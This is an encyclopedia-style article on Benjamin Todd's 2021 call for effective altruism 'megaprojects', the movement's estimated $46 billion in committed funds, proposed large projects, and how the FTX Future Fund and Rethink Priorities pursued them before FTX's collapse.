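# Benjamin Todd's 2021 call for effective altruism megaprojects, and its reassessment after FTX

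## How much money effective altruism seemed to have in 2021

In August 2021 Benjamin Todd, then head of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, called for effective altruism to start "megaprojects", meaning projects that could each spend about $100 million a year cost-effectively. He thought the movement's donors had grown rich faster than its people could find good uses for the money. More than a third of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and vanished when FTX failed in November 2022.

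Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with money and careers. Its followers work mainly on global health, farmed animal welfare, and "longtermist" efforts to improve the far future, chiefly by reducing risks from AI, pandemics and war. Some also work on building the movement itself, which they call "meta". 80,000 Hours counts as meta because it advises people on how to do good with their careers.

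Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of all this. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell, which searches for cost-effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in 2017. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and it reported that it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

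In a London talk in October 2021, published by 80,000 Hours as *The growth of effective altruism*, Todd said that Bankman-Fried took up earning to give after hearing a speaker argue for it at a student event at MIT in 2012. Earning to give means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. Fortune (2022) reported that Bankman-Fried often told journalists that earning to give was his only reason for going into finance, and that he later moved into cryptocurrency for the same reason. When Todd gave his talk, the Financial Times ranked Bankman-Fried as the richest person in the world under 30. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in June 2026, according to Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*.

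### The $46 billion

Todd had argued since 2015 that the movement's money was growing faster than its membership. Around 2019 he began to wonder whether the trend had reversed, because no new donor on the scale of Good Ventures had appeared. Then technology shares and cryptocurrencies soared, and FTX emerged. In July 2021 he reassessed the trend in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* by estimating total committed funds, meaning the wealth that donors guided by effective altruism intended to give away.

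| Donors | $ billion | How Todd reached the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | 22.5 | 90% of Moskovitz's fortune, which Forbes put at $25 billion |
| FTX team | 16.5 | Forbes's $16.2 billion for Bankman-Fried; other co-founders also meant to give |
| GiveWell's other donors | 3.3 | Present value of $100 million a year |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 | A guess, perhaps far too low |
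| Founders Pledge (entrepreneurs) | 0.8 | 25% of $3.1 billion in pledges |
| Giving What We Can (individual pledgers) | 0.5 | $2.3 billion in pledges, if 80% of it never arrives |
| Other medium-sized donors | 0.5 | A guess |
| Total | 46.1 | |

Moskovitz's money makes up 49% of the total and FTX's 36%, so the estimate depends mostly on two fortunes. Todd took 10% off Moskovitz's, but the FTX row is slightly larger than Bankman-Fried's entire net worth. A private funding round that same month, which valued FTX at $18 billion, had added $7.9 billion to that net worth, or about a sixth of the total in the table.

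Other omissions lowered Todd's total. He ignored sympathetic billionaires such as Reid Hoffman and left out at least one new donor he knew of who planned to give around $100 million a year. Sempere (2022), in *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, later put the peak at close to $50 billion, in 2022. This gives some support to Todd's arithmetic but less to the figures he used, since Sempere's figure for Bankman-Fried also came from Forbes. Moskovitz remarked that Forbes's estimate of his wealth was about half of Bloomberg's.

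Todd guessed that the total in 2015 was about $10 billion, most of it from Moskovitz, whose fortune Forbes then put at $8 billion. By 2021 the total had grown 4.6 times, which he gave as 37% a year over five years. Over the six years from 2015 to 2021, the same growth is about 29% a year. He thought most of the increase had come in the previous year or two. FTX, which did not exist in 2015, accounts for nearly half of the increase.

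Spending had grown too, but more slowly. Todd estimated that the community was giving out about $420 million a year, up from perhaps $160 million in 2015, or 21% growth a year. About 60% of it went through Open Philanthropy, which had deliberately held its grants level since 2017 while it hired staff and reviewed its results. The total was roughly 1% of the $46 billion. This comparison makes the case for spending more look stronger than it was, because the $420 million dated from early 2020 and relied on Open Philanthropy's average for 2017 to 2019, whereas the $46 billion included gains from July 2021. Still, giving was well below the level the movement's leaders favoured. At a 2020 meeting, their median answer to how much donors should give each year was 3% of their capital. Moskovitz and Tuna wanted to give away everything in their lifetimes, and Todd expected that to require about $1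 billion a year fairly soon.

The estimate of how many people were in the movement is less certain than the estimate of its money. The research group Rethink Priorities had used a 2019 survey of the movement to estimate 6,500 active members, with a 90% interval from 4,700 to 10,000. It counted people as active if they rated their own engagement at 3 or more out of 5. Todd added 14% growth for 2020 and got 7,400. Counting only those at 4 or more gave about 2,300 in 2019. Todd at first confused the two measures, and corrected the post after publication. The 14% was also uncertain. In the London talk he explained that about as many respondents had called themselves highly engaged in 2020 as the year before, and that the growth came from a lower estimate of the share of members who had answered. He said there was a reasonable chance that membership had not grown at all in 2020.

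### The surplus

Todd called the imbalance a funding overhang: more money than the existing people and projects can use well. To give a feel for its size he worked an example with what he described as "semi-made-up numbers". It sets the income that the donors' wealth could yield indefinitely against the cost of employing part of the membership:

surplus = (withdrawal rate × committed funds) − (share employed × members × pay)

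- **2015:** 2% of $10 billion is $200 million. Employing 30% of 2,500 people at $100,000 each costs $75 million. The surplus is $125 million a year.
- **2021:** 2% of $50 billion is $1,000 million. Employing 30% of 7,500 people at $100,000 each costs $225 million. The surplus is $775 million a year.

In this example, membership triples, money grows fivefold, and the surplus grows about sixfold. Only part of the surplus's growth comes from money growing faster than membership. If both had grown at the same rate, the surplus would have grown at that rate too.

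The result depends on three assumptions: the 2% withdrawal rate, the 30% share and the pay of $100,000. Todd defended the withdrawal rate by writing that past studies of the market often found that an investor holding mainly shares could withdraw 2–3% a year without reducing the capital's real value. Donors willing to run the money down over 30 years could take 3–4%, which would as much as double the income. He offered no such backing for the other two assumptions, but the surplus is fairly robust to both. Doubling the pay would still leave $550 million, and employing all 7,500 people at the original pay would leave $250 million.

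The example includes no costs except members' pay. Effective altruist donors also buy malaria nets and hire people who have never heard of the movement, and the $420 million they were already spending was nearly twice the wage bill in the 2021 case. So the $775 million can't be read as money that donors had no way to spend.

Todd also tried to reach this conclusion by estimating the value of members' future work. He valued each member's work at $50,000 to $500,000 a year and assumed the average career had 20 years left, which gives $1 million to $10 million a person. For 7,400 people, the total is $7.4 billion to $74 billion, with a central figure of about $20 billion, compared with nearly $50 billion of capital. He noted that in the economy as a whole, economists usually think people's skills are worth more than physical capital. His estimate supports the same conclusion, but only weakly,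 because its tenfold range extends above the value of the capital.

He thought the overhang was in longtermist and meta work. It was much less obvious in global health, where GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, could absorb billions. He didn't think the surplus money was wasted, since donors could invest it or pay outsiders such as academics, but he thought the movement was missing opportunities that needed people who shared its outlook. Donors had taken longer to put money to use in AI safety because, unlike biosecurity, it had no existing professional field to fund.

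Within months Todd had stopped using the word "overhang", because it made raising money sound easy. In *Let's stop saying funding overhang*, Todd (2022) recommended talking instead about the "funding bar", which is the lowest cost-effectiveness at which a funder will still pay for a project. More money lowers the bar, but even with the $46 billion, charities below it would still go unfunded. By his figures, the least cost-effective charity that GiveWell would still recommend was about ten times as cost-effective as cash transfers in 2015 and about seven times in 2021. For longtermist work he guessed that the bar had fallen much more steeply, from 10 units to 2.

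### Todd's warnings

Todd called the July figures extremely rough and "mainly estimated off the top of my head", and he had not checked them with the donors. He wrote that the total could easily be off by $10 billion. In October he told his London audience that the figures could easily vary by a factor of five in either direction.

That concession matters because dividing the $50 billion in his example by five cuts the income to $200 million, which turns the surplus into a $25 million shortfall against the wage bill. An overestimate that large seems unlikely, since Moskovitz's share alone was more than two-fifths of the total. But donors changing their minds could have had the same effect, and Todd had mostly not allowed for that, except among Giving What We Can's pledgers.

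Todd wrote that FTX's value "could easily fall 80% in a market crash" or if a competitor displaced it. The founders held most of the shares, so the price would probably collapse if they tried to sell a large part of them. He thought a crash in technology shares and cryptocurrencies was fairly likely in the short term. On his numbers, an 80% fall in the FTX row would have removed $13.2 billion and reduced the surplus in his 2021 example, but still left about $510 million a year.

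The movement's combined wealth was heavily weighted towards Facebook and FTX, then Ethereum and large American technology companies. Todd judged FTX shares and Ethereum to be about five times as volatile as Facebook shares, so they carried most of the risk. He therefore advised most individual donors to hold less of these assets than they otherwise would, to diversify the movement's overall holdings. The imbalance grew over the next few months, and by October Forbes estimated Bankman-Fried's wealth at more than $20 billion.

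In the comments on the Forum copy of Todd's *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), one reader worried that the headline about growing funds would draw attention away from the caveat about cryptocurrency, and that people would make choices they would regret if the money turned out not to be there. Todd agreed that such things deserved thought, but he was "pretty worried about issues in the opposite direction", where people were not ambitious enough.

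### Scarce people, and less need for donors

If money was plentiful, people who could use it well became more valuable. Todd named three kinds: researchers with ideas for projects that could use large sums, people able to run those projects and hire for them, and grantmakers able to judge them. He had in mind the sort of person who could lead an AI research lab or found CSET, a think tank on security and emerging technology. He roughly estimated that a donor would typically have to give more than $3 million a year, and often more than $10 million, to match the contribution of one person well suited to such a role. For junior and supporting roles, his estimate was $400,000 to $4 million.

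Several readers asked why salaries weren't higher if people were worth that much and donors had so much money. Todd replied that doubling salaries might enlarge the pool of candidates by only about 10%. If ten staff are paid $100,000 each and each produces $1 million of value a year, the net gain is $9 million. Doubling everyone's pay to attract an eleventh would reduce the net gain to $8.8 million, while a 20% raise that attracted the same person would increase it to about $9.7 million. Whether higher pay is worthwhile therefore depends on how strongly people respond to it, and Todd's evidence was mainly his impression from hiring at 80,000 Hours, where salary rarely seemed decisive. One critic doubted that members were so indifferent to money, reasoning that most of the movement's software engineers and consultants would then be giving away more than half their income, and far fewer did.

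Todd called FTX's success "arguably a huge vindication" of earning to give, but the fortune it produced made additional donations less valuable. He urged people early in their careers to consider other options first, and those already earning to give to think seriously about switching. He still saw a case for earning to give in some situations, because medium-sized donors could back small projects that Open Philanthropy would never get to, anyone could save now and give later, and global health still needed money. But in the comments he said that even someone earning $1 million a year, with little prospect of earning much more, should spend several months looking into direct work.

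## The argument for projects that spend $100 million a year

Todd (2021), in *Effective altruism needs more 'megaprojects'*, a Twitter thread of 5 August, argued that if donors had more money than the movement's projects could use, one remedy was to start projects that could use more. Most of the movement's projects could use up to about $10 million a year well, and he wanted more that could use $100 million. The largest organisations from before 2015 were still among the largest. They included Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, 80,000 Hours and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI. Todd found this striking, because "additional resources should make new types of project possible".

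Todd thought leaders and good ideas had become scarcer than money, so he called for entrepreneurs. He warned, though, that the work required different skills from those needed in Silicon Valley.

In his October talk in London, which 80,000 Hours published, Todd also criticised his own organisation for running the same programmes as before the money arrived. Raising the movement's spending from about $400 million a year to the $1 billion he thought it needed would take about sixty new projects at $10 million a year, or six at $100 million. He admitted he didn't know what those six projects should be.

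He also took encouragement from Bankman-Fried's success. Perhaps 1,000 people were seriously planning their careers around effective altruism in 2015, and one of them had since made billions, which Todd called "pretty good odds". This was weak evidence for aiming high, because Todd had picked out the most successful member after the fact and didn't count those who had aimed as high and failed.

### Three large projects against ten medium ones

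Todd's thread included a comparison. Three megaprojects would do more good in total than ten medium-sized projects, even if each dollar in them did a third less good. Let one unit be the good that a medium project does with $1 million:

| | Three large projects | Ten medium projects |
|---|---|---|
| Spending a year | $300 million | $100 million |
| Good done per $1 million | 2/3 unit | 1 unit |
| Total good done | 200 units | 100 units |
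| Left over from $300 million | Nothing | $200 million |

The comparison doesn't include any value for the $200 million in the last row. As an illustration that is not part of Todd's argument, suppose each leftover dollar later does *b* times as much good as a dollar in a medium project. The ten medium projects and the leftover money then yield 100 + 200*b* units, and the large projects do more good only if *b* is below 0.5.

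Whether it was below 0.5 depended on what donors would otherwise do with the money. In the London talk, Todd described two options. Donors could spend quickly on the most scalable thing they could find, which for longtermists might be green energy research. That field already received $35 billion a year and could absorb billions more at similar returns. Or donors could wait for something better, as they were mostly doing. They hoped the projects they were backing were ten or more times as effective as green energy research.

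If the leftover money goes to green energy research, *b* is about 0.1, and the large projects come out ahead, 200 units to 120. If donors who wait will find projects as good as the ones they already fund, *b* is 1, and the medium projects come out ahead, 300 to 200. So the more justified donors were in waiting, the weaker the case for large projects that did less good per dollar.

The assumption that large projects do a third less good per dollar than medium ones matters just as much. If they did half as much good per dollar, they would be the better choice only if *b* were below 0.25. If they did a third as much, they would do no better than the medium projects even if the leftover money were worthless.

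Evidence from development programmes suggests that a third is not a cautious guess. *The absorption problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the economist John List's finding that 50 to 90% of programmes lose a substantial share of their measured effect when they grow. One charity's programme raised test scores by 0.18 standard deviations, but researchers detected no effect when the government ran it nationally. That expansion also involved a change of management, and an AI or biosecurity organisation might grow without handing its work to a ministry. Donors would still need a reason to expect a better result.

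Todd also argued that large projects train staff and draw attention to a cause, and that they make better use of leaders if the movement is short of them. In his example, each large project yields about 67 units and each medium one yields 10, so a founder who could run either would do far more good with the large one. But presumably fewer people can run an organisation that spends $100 million a year than one that spends $10 million.

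### Research charities and the limits of growth

Research and advocacy charities, the movement's usual kind, may be unable to grow to $100 million a year. Kirsten (2021), in *Most research/advocacy charities are not scalable*, pointed out that GiveWell spent about $6 million in 2020, excluding the grants it passed on, and would have to become about 17 times as large to spend $100 million. A charity with that budget that spent half of it on staff, at $200,000 each, would need 250 employees. By contrast, the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bednets, spent $65 million that year. Kirsten concluded that founders who wanted scale should deliver something physical and learn to negotiate contracts and manage supply chains.

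Commenters gave counterexamples. Nineteen American universities had annual research budgets above $1 billion, and the research organisation RTI had a budget of nearly $1 billion. Kirsten agreed that RTI was a good one. Others pointed out that scholarships and digital services could also use large sums. But one commenter noted that effective altruist organisations often want staff with a detailed understanding of the movement's thinking, which few people have. Another expected this to matter less as fields matured and researchers broke big questions into better-defined ones that outsiders could answer. On that view, research organisations could eventually spend $100 million a year, but not as soon as Todd wanted to put the money to use.

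Todd mostly agreed with Kirsten. He wanted founders to maximise cost-effectiveness multiplied by scale, and he thought they focused too much on cost-effectiveness because they were used to thinking like small donors. But he added that research and advocacy groups could often be ten times as cost-effective as big physical projects, so a $10 million research group might do as much good as a $100 million physical project.

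This is hard to reconcile with the comparison in his thread. Three physical projects at $100 million each yield 30 units, while ten research groups, which are ten times as cost-effective, yield 100 units for a third of the money. Very large projects are worth starting only if they keep most of the cost-effectiveness of small ones, and Kirsten objected that the movement's most cost-effective work was the hardest to expand.

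A commenter called Lukas also amended Todd's formula so that a founder would subtract the good each dollar could have done elsewhere, then multiply by scale. For Todd's three large and ten medium projects, this gives the same threshold of 0.5.

### Size as a means

Michael Aird, a researcher in the movement, objected to how people had begun to talk about the size of projects. In *Why and how to be excited about megaprojects*, Aird (2022) wrote that spending is an input and that nobody should value a project for how much money it absorbs. He thought 80,000 Hours and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had probably done enough good to justify megaproject-scale spending, and that it was even better that they had cost far less.

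Yet Aird wanted people to look for large projects. Many things worth doing are expensive, and the movement had rarely considered them because it was used to looking for bargains. Running large projects also teaches people skills they can use again. He thought economies of scale might make some large projects as cost-effective as small ones, though he said he had hardly thought about this.

A comment under Aird's post showed how a large project can be worth more than a bargain. It imagined a movement with $2 billion and these options:

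- **Alpha:** $100,000 buys 1,000 units of good, once.
- **Beta:** $100 million buys 200,000 units, once.
- **Gamma:** $1 billion buys 300,000 units, once.
- **Cash transfers:** every $2,000 buys one unit, without limit.

Researchers can also find a second Alpha or a second Beta for $200,000. A second Beta is the better choice, even though Alpha costs $100 a unit and Beta costs $500. A movement that buys Alpha and Beta, finds a second Beta and puts the rest into cash transfers gets 1,300,850 units, compared with 1,151,800 if it finds a second Alpha instead. (The commenter gave the first total as 1,350,350, but the error doesn't change the result.) Gamma, the largest project, isn't worth buying because at $3,333 a unit it is worse than cash transfers.

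This improves on the comparison in Todd's thread because it gives the leftover money a value. Cash transfers set a minimum in global health, but longtermist work had no equivalent, as a commenter under Kirsten's post complained. Without one, founders couldn't tell whether a scalable project had to be among the best in its field or merely good.

Some readers objected to the word "megaproject", which usually means a dam, a railway or another undertaking that costs $1 billion or more. Such projects have a reputation for running late and over budget. A project that spends $100 million a year would also reach $1 billion in ten years. But the reputation comes largely from projects that somebody has to plan at full size before learning whether they work. Todd instead meant projects that could reach $100 million a year, and he accepted that finding them might take "a bigger pipeline of smaller projects".

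### The dispute over "funding overhang"

Todd's claim that money was plentiful also puzzled people who were trying to raise it. One commenter under Kirsten's post wrote that founders acted as if money were scarce because they found it hard to get. Another noticed that the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for movement-building, had only about $65,000 available according to its website. The fund's chair replied that it had at least $290,000, and later revised the figure to $444,000.

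In London, Todd said he had caused this kind of confusion twice. Before he spoke of a "funding overhang", he had called the movement "talent constrained", and people had thought it would be easy to get a job. Donors had plenty of money only for projects above a very high bar for cost-effectiveness. They also allowed for founders' optimism, so a new charity might need to aim for ten times that bar.

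By July 2022 markets had fallen, and people were asking where the funding overhang had gone. Todd answered in *Let's stop saying funding overhang* that the term wrongly implied there was a correct amount of money, when more always does some good. He imagined ranking every opportunity of the coming decades by cost-effectiveness and paying for them from the top until the money ran out. The last opportunity funded sets the funding bar, so the fall in markets had raised the bar a little. He estimated that GiveWell's bar had gone back up from seven times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers to eight, and the longtermist bar from 2 units to 3. He thought such changes were too small to affect most decisions, unlike the much larger fall in the bar since 2015.

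The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt thought the old term still described something real. His *What I mean by "funding overhang"* (2022), published the same day, compares the flow of people offering to do projects with the flow of money available to pay for them. When far more people offer than the money can support, as in many academic fields, extra money puts more of them to work. When there is far more money than people can use, extra money mostly goes unspent that year, while an extra capable person can start work without displacing anyone. He thought direct longtermist work had been in this second situation for some time.

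He still thought donations were useful, because donors could save the money for a time when it was scarcer or spend it in areas that could still absorb it. In his exchange with Todd, he said he thought spending more now had close to zero value for some key work, but having more money at all had a value well above zero. Todd's comparison of large and medium projects depends on the same distinction. Even if donors can't use the leftover $200 million this year, it may be valuable later, and a large project has to beat that value.

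Todd agreed that Cotton-Barratt had identified something real, but preferred to say that the movement had become "less funding constrained". Vaidehi Agarwalla, another commenter, saw this as part of a pattern in which 80,000 Hours promoted ideas in catchy posts and later told people they were taking them too far. Her examples were earning to give, consulting careers and "talent gaps". Todd replied that he wanted to get better at predicting misunderstandings. He thought earning to give had been the most damaging case, and doubted that anyone had chosen the wrong career because of "funding overhang".

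### Easy money

By the spring of 2022 the new money was visible. Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, described student groups that offered weekly restaurant dinners and all-expenses-paid retreats, in a movement whose members had once felt uneasy about eating out. He thought most of this spending was probably worthwhile, but both critics and committed members told him it looked wasteful and self-serving. He also feared that the money would distort people's judgement. Some student organisers had told him that they weren't convinced by longtermism but were following the money. If enough people did that, the movement would depend on a few grantmakers to notice its mistakes.

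Other members had the opposite reaction. One commenter said the movement's earlier reluctance to spend had put him off because it suggested that people cared more about seeming altruistic than about results. Todd argued that the movement had lost frugality as a hard-to-fake signal of altruism, and suggested replacing it with others, such as giving away 10% of one's income. Another commenter wanted funders to refuse anyone who mainly sought power or prestige, even when a simple calculation favoured paying them.

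In May 2022 the philosopher Will MacAskill, whose talk at MIT had led Bankman-Fried to earn to give, tried to answer both sides. His *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* called for "judicious ambition". He warned that the movement could fail by wasting money, backing harmful projects or spoiling its own culture. He thought it was more likely to fail by thinking too small, partly because people get blamed for projects that go wrong but hardly ever for projects they didn't start. He agreed with Todd that scalable projects had become more valuable, even at lower cost-effectiveness. He also stressed that the bar for funding was still high. The FTX Future Fund, the longtermist grantmaker funded by Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, had rejected more than 95% of applicants in its recent open call.

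MacAskill saw small grants as a way to find large projects. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $100,000 each, and 99 achieve nothing. The other reveals a project that can absorb $100 million and do 20% more good per dollar than the funder's least effective grants. The funder has spent $10 million to gain the equivalent of $20 million. In this approach, the large project has to do more good than the alternative use of the money, and the funder tests it before paying for it at full size.

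The example assumes that failed grants do no harm, and a calculation that leaves out harm will almost always favour spending. MacAskill made the same assumption when he calculated that a $200 retreat would pay for itself if it had better than a one in 500,000 chance of inspiring someone to earn and donate $100 million, though he wrote elsewhere in the post that the harm a charitable project can do is "basically unbounded".

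He recognised that the movement's funds could shrink a lot, "especially if FTX crashes". But he expected them to grow, and he advised preparing mainly for growth because the movement could do more good in that case. If the money didn't come, the movement could leave the extra capacity unused. That would have a downside, since the capacity would consist largely of people who had taken jobs and made plans relying on the money.

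## The projects people proposed and what became of them

On 6 August 2021, the day after Todd's thread, Nathan Young asked on the Effective Altruism Forum which projects could one day spend $100 million a year. Small projects counted if they could grow that large. He got 56 answers. People suggested buying magazines, taking over America's private prisons and cloning the mathematician John von Neumann, although another commenter pointed out that cloning people is illegal almost everywhere. Few answers included a budget, and several of those budgets were too small to qualify.

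### Proposals for AI safety

One commenter listed AI safety as a possible megaproject but added that the movement was already doing it and "the key players may not have room for funding". Someone suggested in reply that Redwood Research, an AI safety group that seemed keen to grow, had the most room. They added that even if existing groups couldn't use more money, people should look for other ways to spend it on AI safety, because the field was tiny compared with the effort to make AI more capable.

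Information security drew the most detailed discussion. The proposal was to spend $100 million a year on about ten world-class experts and whatever they needed to protect the movement's own organisations and AI companies such as Anthropic. The proposer had asked around and kept hearing either that security was weak but nobody was likely to attack yet, or that good security people were hard to find. Apparently no security professional in the movement was willing to work on the problem full time, which suggests that people were at least as scarce as money.

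Another commenter wanted to rebuild the whole computing stack, from processors to applications, so that it would be secure and open to inspection. The costing assumed ten designers each for hardware, operating systems and compilers, at $500,000 a year, and 50 developers and testers at $300,000:

(30 × $500,000) + (50 × $300,000) = $30 million a year

On these figures, $100 million would last a little over three years. The estimate covered only design, because the commenter expected sales to pay for manufacturing. The commenter later mentioned tens of millions a year for perhaps a decade, which is a large project but well short of $100 million a year.

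Some readers doubted that it would work, because a secure operating system is little use to people who run insecure applications on it. One sceptic expected ordinary weaknesses, such as staff falling for phishing emails, to matter more. The reply was that attackers would move down to the chips if nobody secured those too. Another reader wondered why no large company had already built such a system, given how much it would save them.

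A more damaging objection came from a commenter who said that every security specialist they knew, including some who worked for the American or Israeli government, agreed that no feasible spending would keep out an advanced state that was determined to get in. Anyone who needed that much protection couldn't "put anything on a computer". Better security might still stop criminals and less capable governments, but that is less than the proposal seemed to offer.

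Another answer proposed $100 million a year in prizes for interpretability, research on reading what a model is computing. Judges would reward work by how much closer it brought people to understanding a human-level AI's thoughts and goals, ideally without millions of hours of labour. The sum matched the target in Young's question, and the answer included no estimate of how much research there would be to reward.

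Prizes also pay out after the work is done, but researchers need money before they start. The same proposer had suggested that donors buy certificates for good deeds at least a year after the deeds were done, and a reader raised the same problem with that idea. The answer was that speculators could buy the certificates early to supply the money. Another reader warned that a donor who looked only at results would reward reckless projects that happened to turn out well. To avoid this, the donor would also have to count harm that could have happened but didn't.

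Training large models for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was a stronger candidate for funding. One commenter thought that work on aligning models with superhuman ability in a narrow area could use at least $100 million, especially if researchers trained their own models instead of only adjusting existing ones. A research group can buy more computing power without hiring hundreds of people, so this proposal largely avoided the staffing problem that Kirsten had identified. But the commenter also noted that Anthropic, founded earlier that year, seemed to be planning exactly this.

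One person suggested that donors buy shares in AI companies to influence their decisions, and thought that the sums could be very large and the investment might even make a profit. Unlike the other proposals, this one would leave donors with something they could sell later. The money would also help the companies build more powerful systems, so the case for buying shares depends on how much influence they bring. In a follow-up to Young's question, Grimm, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested buying whole AI labs, and gave Google's purchase of DeepMind for $500 million in 2014 as a precedent.

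Someone else proposed institutes at well-known universities, mainly for AI safety, but gave no budget. Grimm and colleagues estimated one using Germany's Max Planck Society, which had €2.5 billion for its 86 research institutes in 2019, or roughly €30 million each. They imagined three to five similar institutes, covering AI safety and the movement's other causes, which would cost about €90 million to €150 million a year. They also suggested a very large think tank, comparable to Brookings, which spent more than $90 million a year, or RAND, which spent about $340 million. They thought the main constraint on the think tank might be a lack of trusted senior people.

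### Which proposals were large enough

The costings below come from Young's question and the follow-up list. Most are guesses that somebody made in a few minutes.

| Proposal | Basis of the estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Regular surveys of academic experts | 50 experts in each of 20 fields, at $10,000 each | $10 million a year |
| Replacing the MacArthur Foundation in nuclear policy | The foundation's past grants | About $20 million a year |
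| Secure computing stack | 80 staff | $30 million a year |
| Campaigns for approval voting, which lets people vote for several candidates | A campaign group's own plans | $50 million a year, perhaps $100 million |
| Forecasting organisation | 400 employees at $250,000 each | $100 million a year |
| Three to five research institutes | Average Max Planck institute | €90–150 million a year |
| Cash transfers | GiveDirectly's payments in 2020 | $211 million a year |
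| Network to detect new pathogens at US ports of entry | Published proposal | $700 million a year, plus $700 million to set up |
| Refuges | One commenter's revised guess | Over $1 billion, mostly to build |

The proposed forecasting organisation meets the target only because the commenter designed it to. The commenter thought 400 employees was about as many as could work well. GiveDirectly already qualified, though most of its 2020 transfers went to people in the United States.

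Nuclear policy looked like the easiest project to start. The MacArthur Foundation, which was leaving the field, had made 231 grants worth more than $100 million since 2015, and supplied perhaps half of non-government funding for nuclear policy worldwide. A new funder could hire its staff and take over its list of grantees. But a reply pointed out that MacArthur's grants came to about $20 million a year. Even the field's leading private funder was spending only a fifth of Todd's threshold. Others thought that anyone taking over should first find out why MacArthur was leaving, since it might have concluded that the grants weren't working.

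The pathogen network, which its designers called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, would look for new pathogens by sequencing genetic material in wastewater. The version covering all American ports of entry would have cost $1.4 billion in its first year, more than three times what Todd thought the whole movement was spending. One commenter thought a smaller, $100 million pilot would cover five to ten states, while Grimm and colleagues thought it would cover one to three.

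Refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe, fitted Todd's definition worst. The commenter who proposed them first guessed they would cost $100 million a year, but later concluded that even a basic version would cost over $1 billion to build, mostly for digging and for bunkers with their own nuclear power plants, and much less than $100 million a year to run. A refuge is therefore a megaproject in the ordinary sense, and donors would have to pay for most of it before they knew whether it worked.

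Other members wrote longer lists for biosecurity and animal welfare. By early 2022 the movement had plenty of project ideas and a funder looking for them.

### The Future Fund's search

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, its staff said they planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, and were "particularly keen" on projects that could grow very large. In *The Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition*, Beckstead (2022) offered $5,000 for each idea good enough to add to the fund's list, and more for exceptional ones.

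The FTX Future Fund's project ideas competition drew nearly 1,000 entries, about twice as many as the staff had expected. Three of the six ideas that won a place on the list concerned AI. Two proposed organisations that would supply training data or careful human judgements to alignment researchers, and the third proposed commissioning detailed, realistic stories about how AI might develop. But according to the fund's *Awards for the Future Fund’s Project Ideas Competition*, none of the entries seemed exceptional enough to earn more than the standard prize. The staff were surprised that they had already thought of most of the ideas they liked.

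The competition asked only for ideas, while the fund's open call offered money to carry them out. The open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted 69 of them, for about $26 million. Some applicants asked for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars. The FTX Future Fund (2022) reported that most of these requests were unsuitable, because its staff wanted projects that would start small and grow once they had shown promise. The staff had also hoped to attract founders from outside the movement, such as technology entrepreneurs, but few applied. A reader objected that three weeks was too short for an outsider with a job to hear about the fund and plan an organisation. That objection seems fair, and it makes the low number of outside applicants weaker evidence that such founders didn't exist.

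By the middle of 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, the largest of which was $15 million. AI accounted for 76 of them and $20 million, an average of about $260,000 each. The staff's favorite method was to give more than 100 people their own budgets and let them choose the recipients. These people had made 168 grants, 110 of them for less than $50,000. The fund had set out to find a few enormous projects but had more success with many small ones, partly because small grants took less staff time.

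Some of the grants resembled much smaller versions of the projects proposed in answer to Young's question. The fund put $50,000 into a contest to find models with hidden triggers that would change their behaviour, and $30,000 into prizes for research on making computer vision harder to fool. It gave $1.5 million for the mathematician Lionel Levine and his students at Cornell to study alignment. SecureBio, whose plans included an early warning system for pandemics, got $1.2 million. The $15 million grant went to Longview Philanthropy, which would pass it on to other groups, including some working on nuclear weapons policy. The staff already knew most of the ideas they liked, so the forum may have had little influence on these grants.

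### Rethink Priorities' attempt

Rethink Priorities made the most systematic attempt to turn the call into projects. In early 2022 it started a longtermist team to identify megaprojects worth launching and find founders for them. It also announced a second team to help launch large projects that could use the movement's surplus capital (Rethink Priorities, 2022).

In its review of the year, Rethink Priorities described how its longtermist team chose among project ideas. The team collected a few hundred from existing lists and conversations with experts, then removed duplicates and anything too vague or too small, which left slightly more than 100. Staff scored these on likely impact at full size, tractability, risk of harm, cost and fit with the team's skills. They then studied the most interesting ideas for about ten hours each, and had finished 13 of 20 planned studies when FTX failed.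 The scoring model was nearly ready to share by then, but the loss of so much money made it much less useful.

Through the end of November, the team had about five full-time staff and spent about $721,000. The projects it helped start were small. One ran a ten-day workshop for 13 Brazilian students, and another gave career advice to about 110 professionals. The team's leader, Linch Zhang, also spent part of the year looking for people to build refuges. He recommended grants for an architect in training and an engineer to explore the work, but he never found a team he thought could lead it. By December he no longer thought donors should pay for construction. He roughly estimated that the movement had perhaps a quarter of the money it had started the year with, and he expected powerful AI sooner than he had before.

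The fall of FTX is only part of the explanation. Zhang wrote that the team had already moved towards smaller projects, partly because it was "significantly easier" to find small ones that looked cost-effective, and partly because of what its members preferred to work on. The Future Fund had a similar experience while money was still plentiful. But 13 studies of ten hours each are weak evidence that good large projects are rare, and a team that likes small projects will probably find more of them. By the spring of 2023 the team had been renamed the Existential Security Team. Rethink Priorities (2023) attributed the team's new strategy partly to AI projects that now looked more tractable.

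### FTX's stake in Anthropic

The largest sum for anything resembling the forum's AI proposals came from outside the Future Fund. In October 2021, two months after Young's question, Bankman-Fried put $500 million into Anthropic through Alameda Research, his trading firm. Anthropic then had about 40 employees and no product, according to Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026). The investment bought about 13.5% of the company and was 25 times what the Future Fund had spent on AI by mid-2022.

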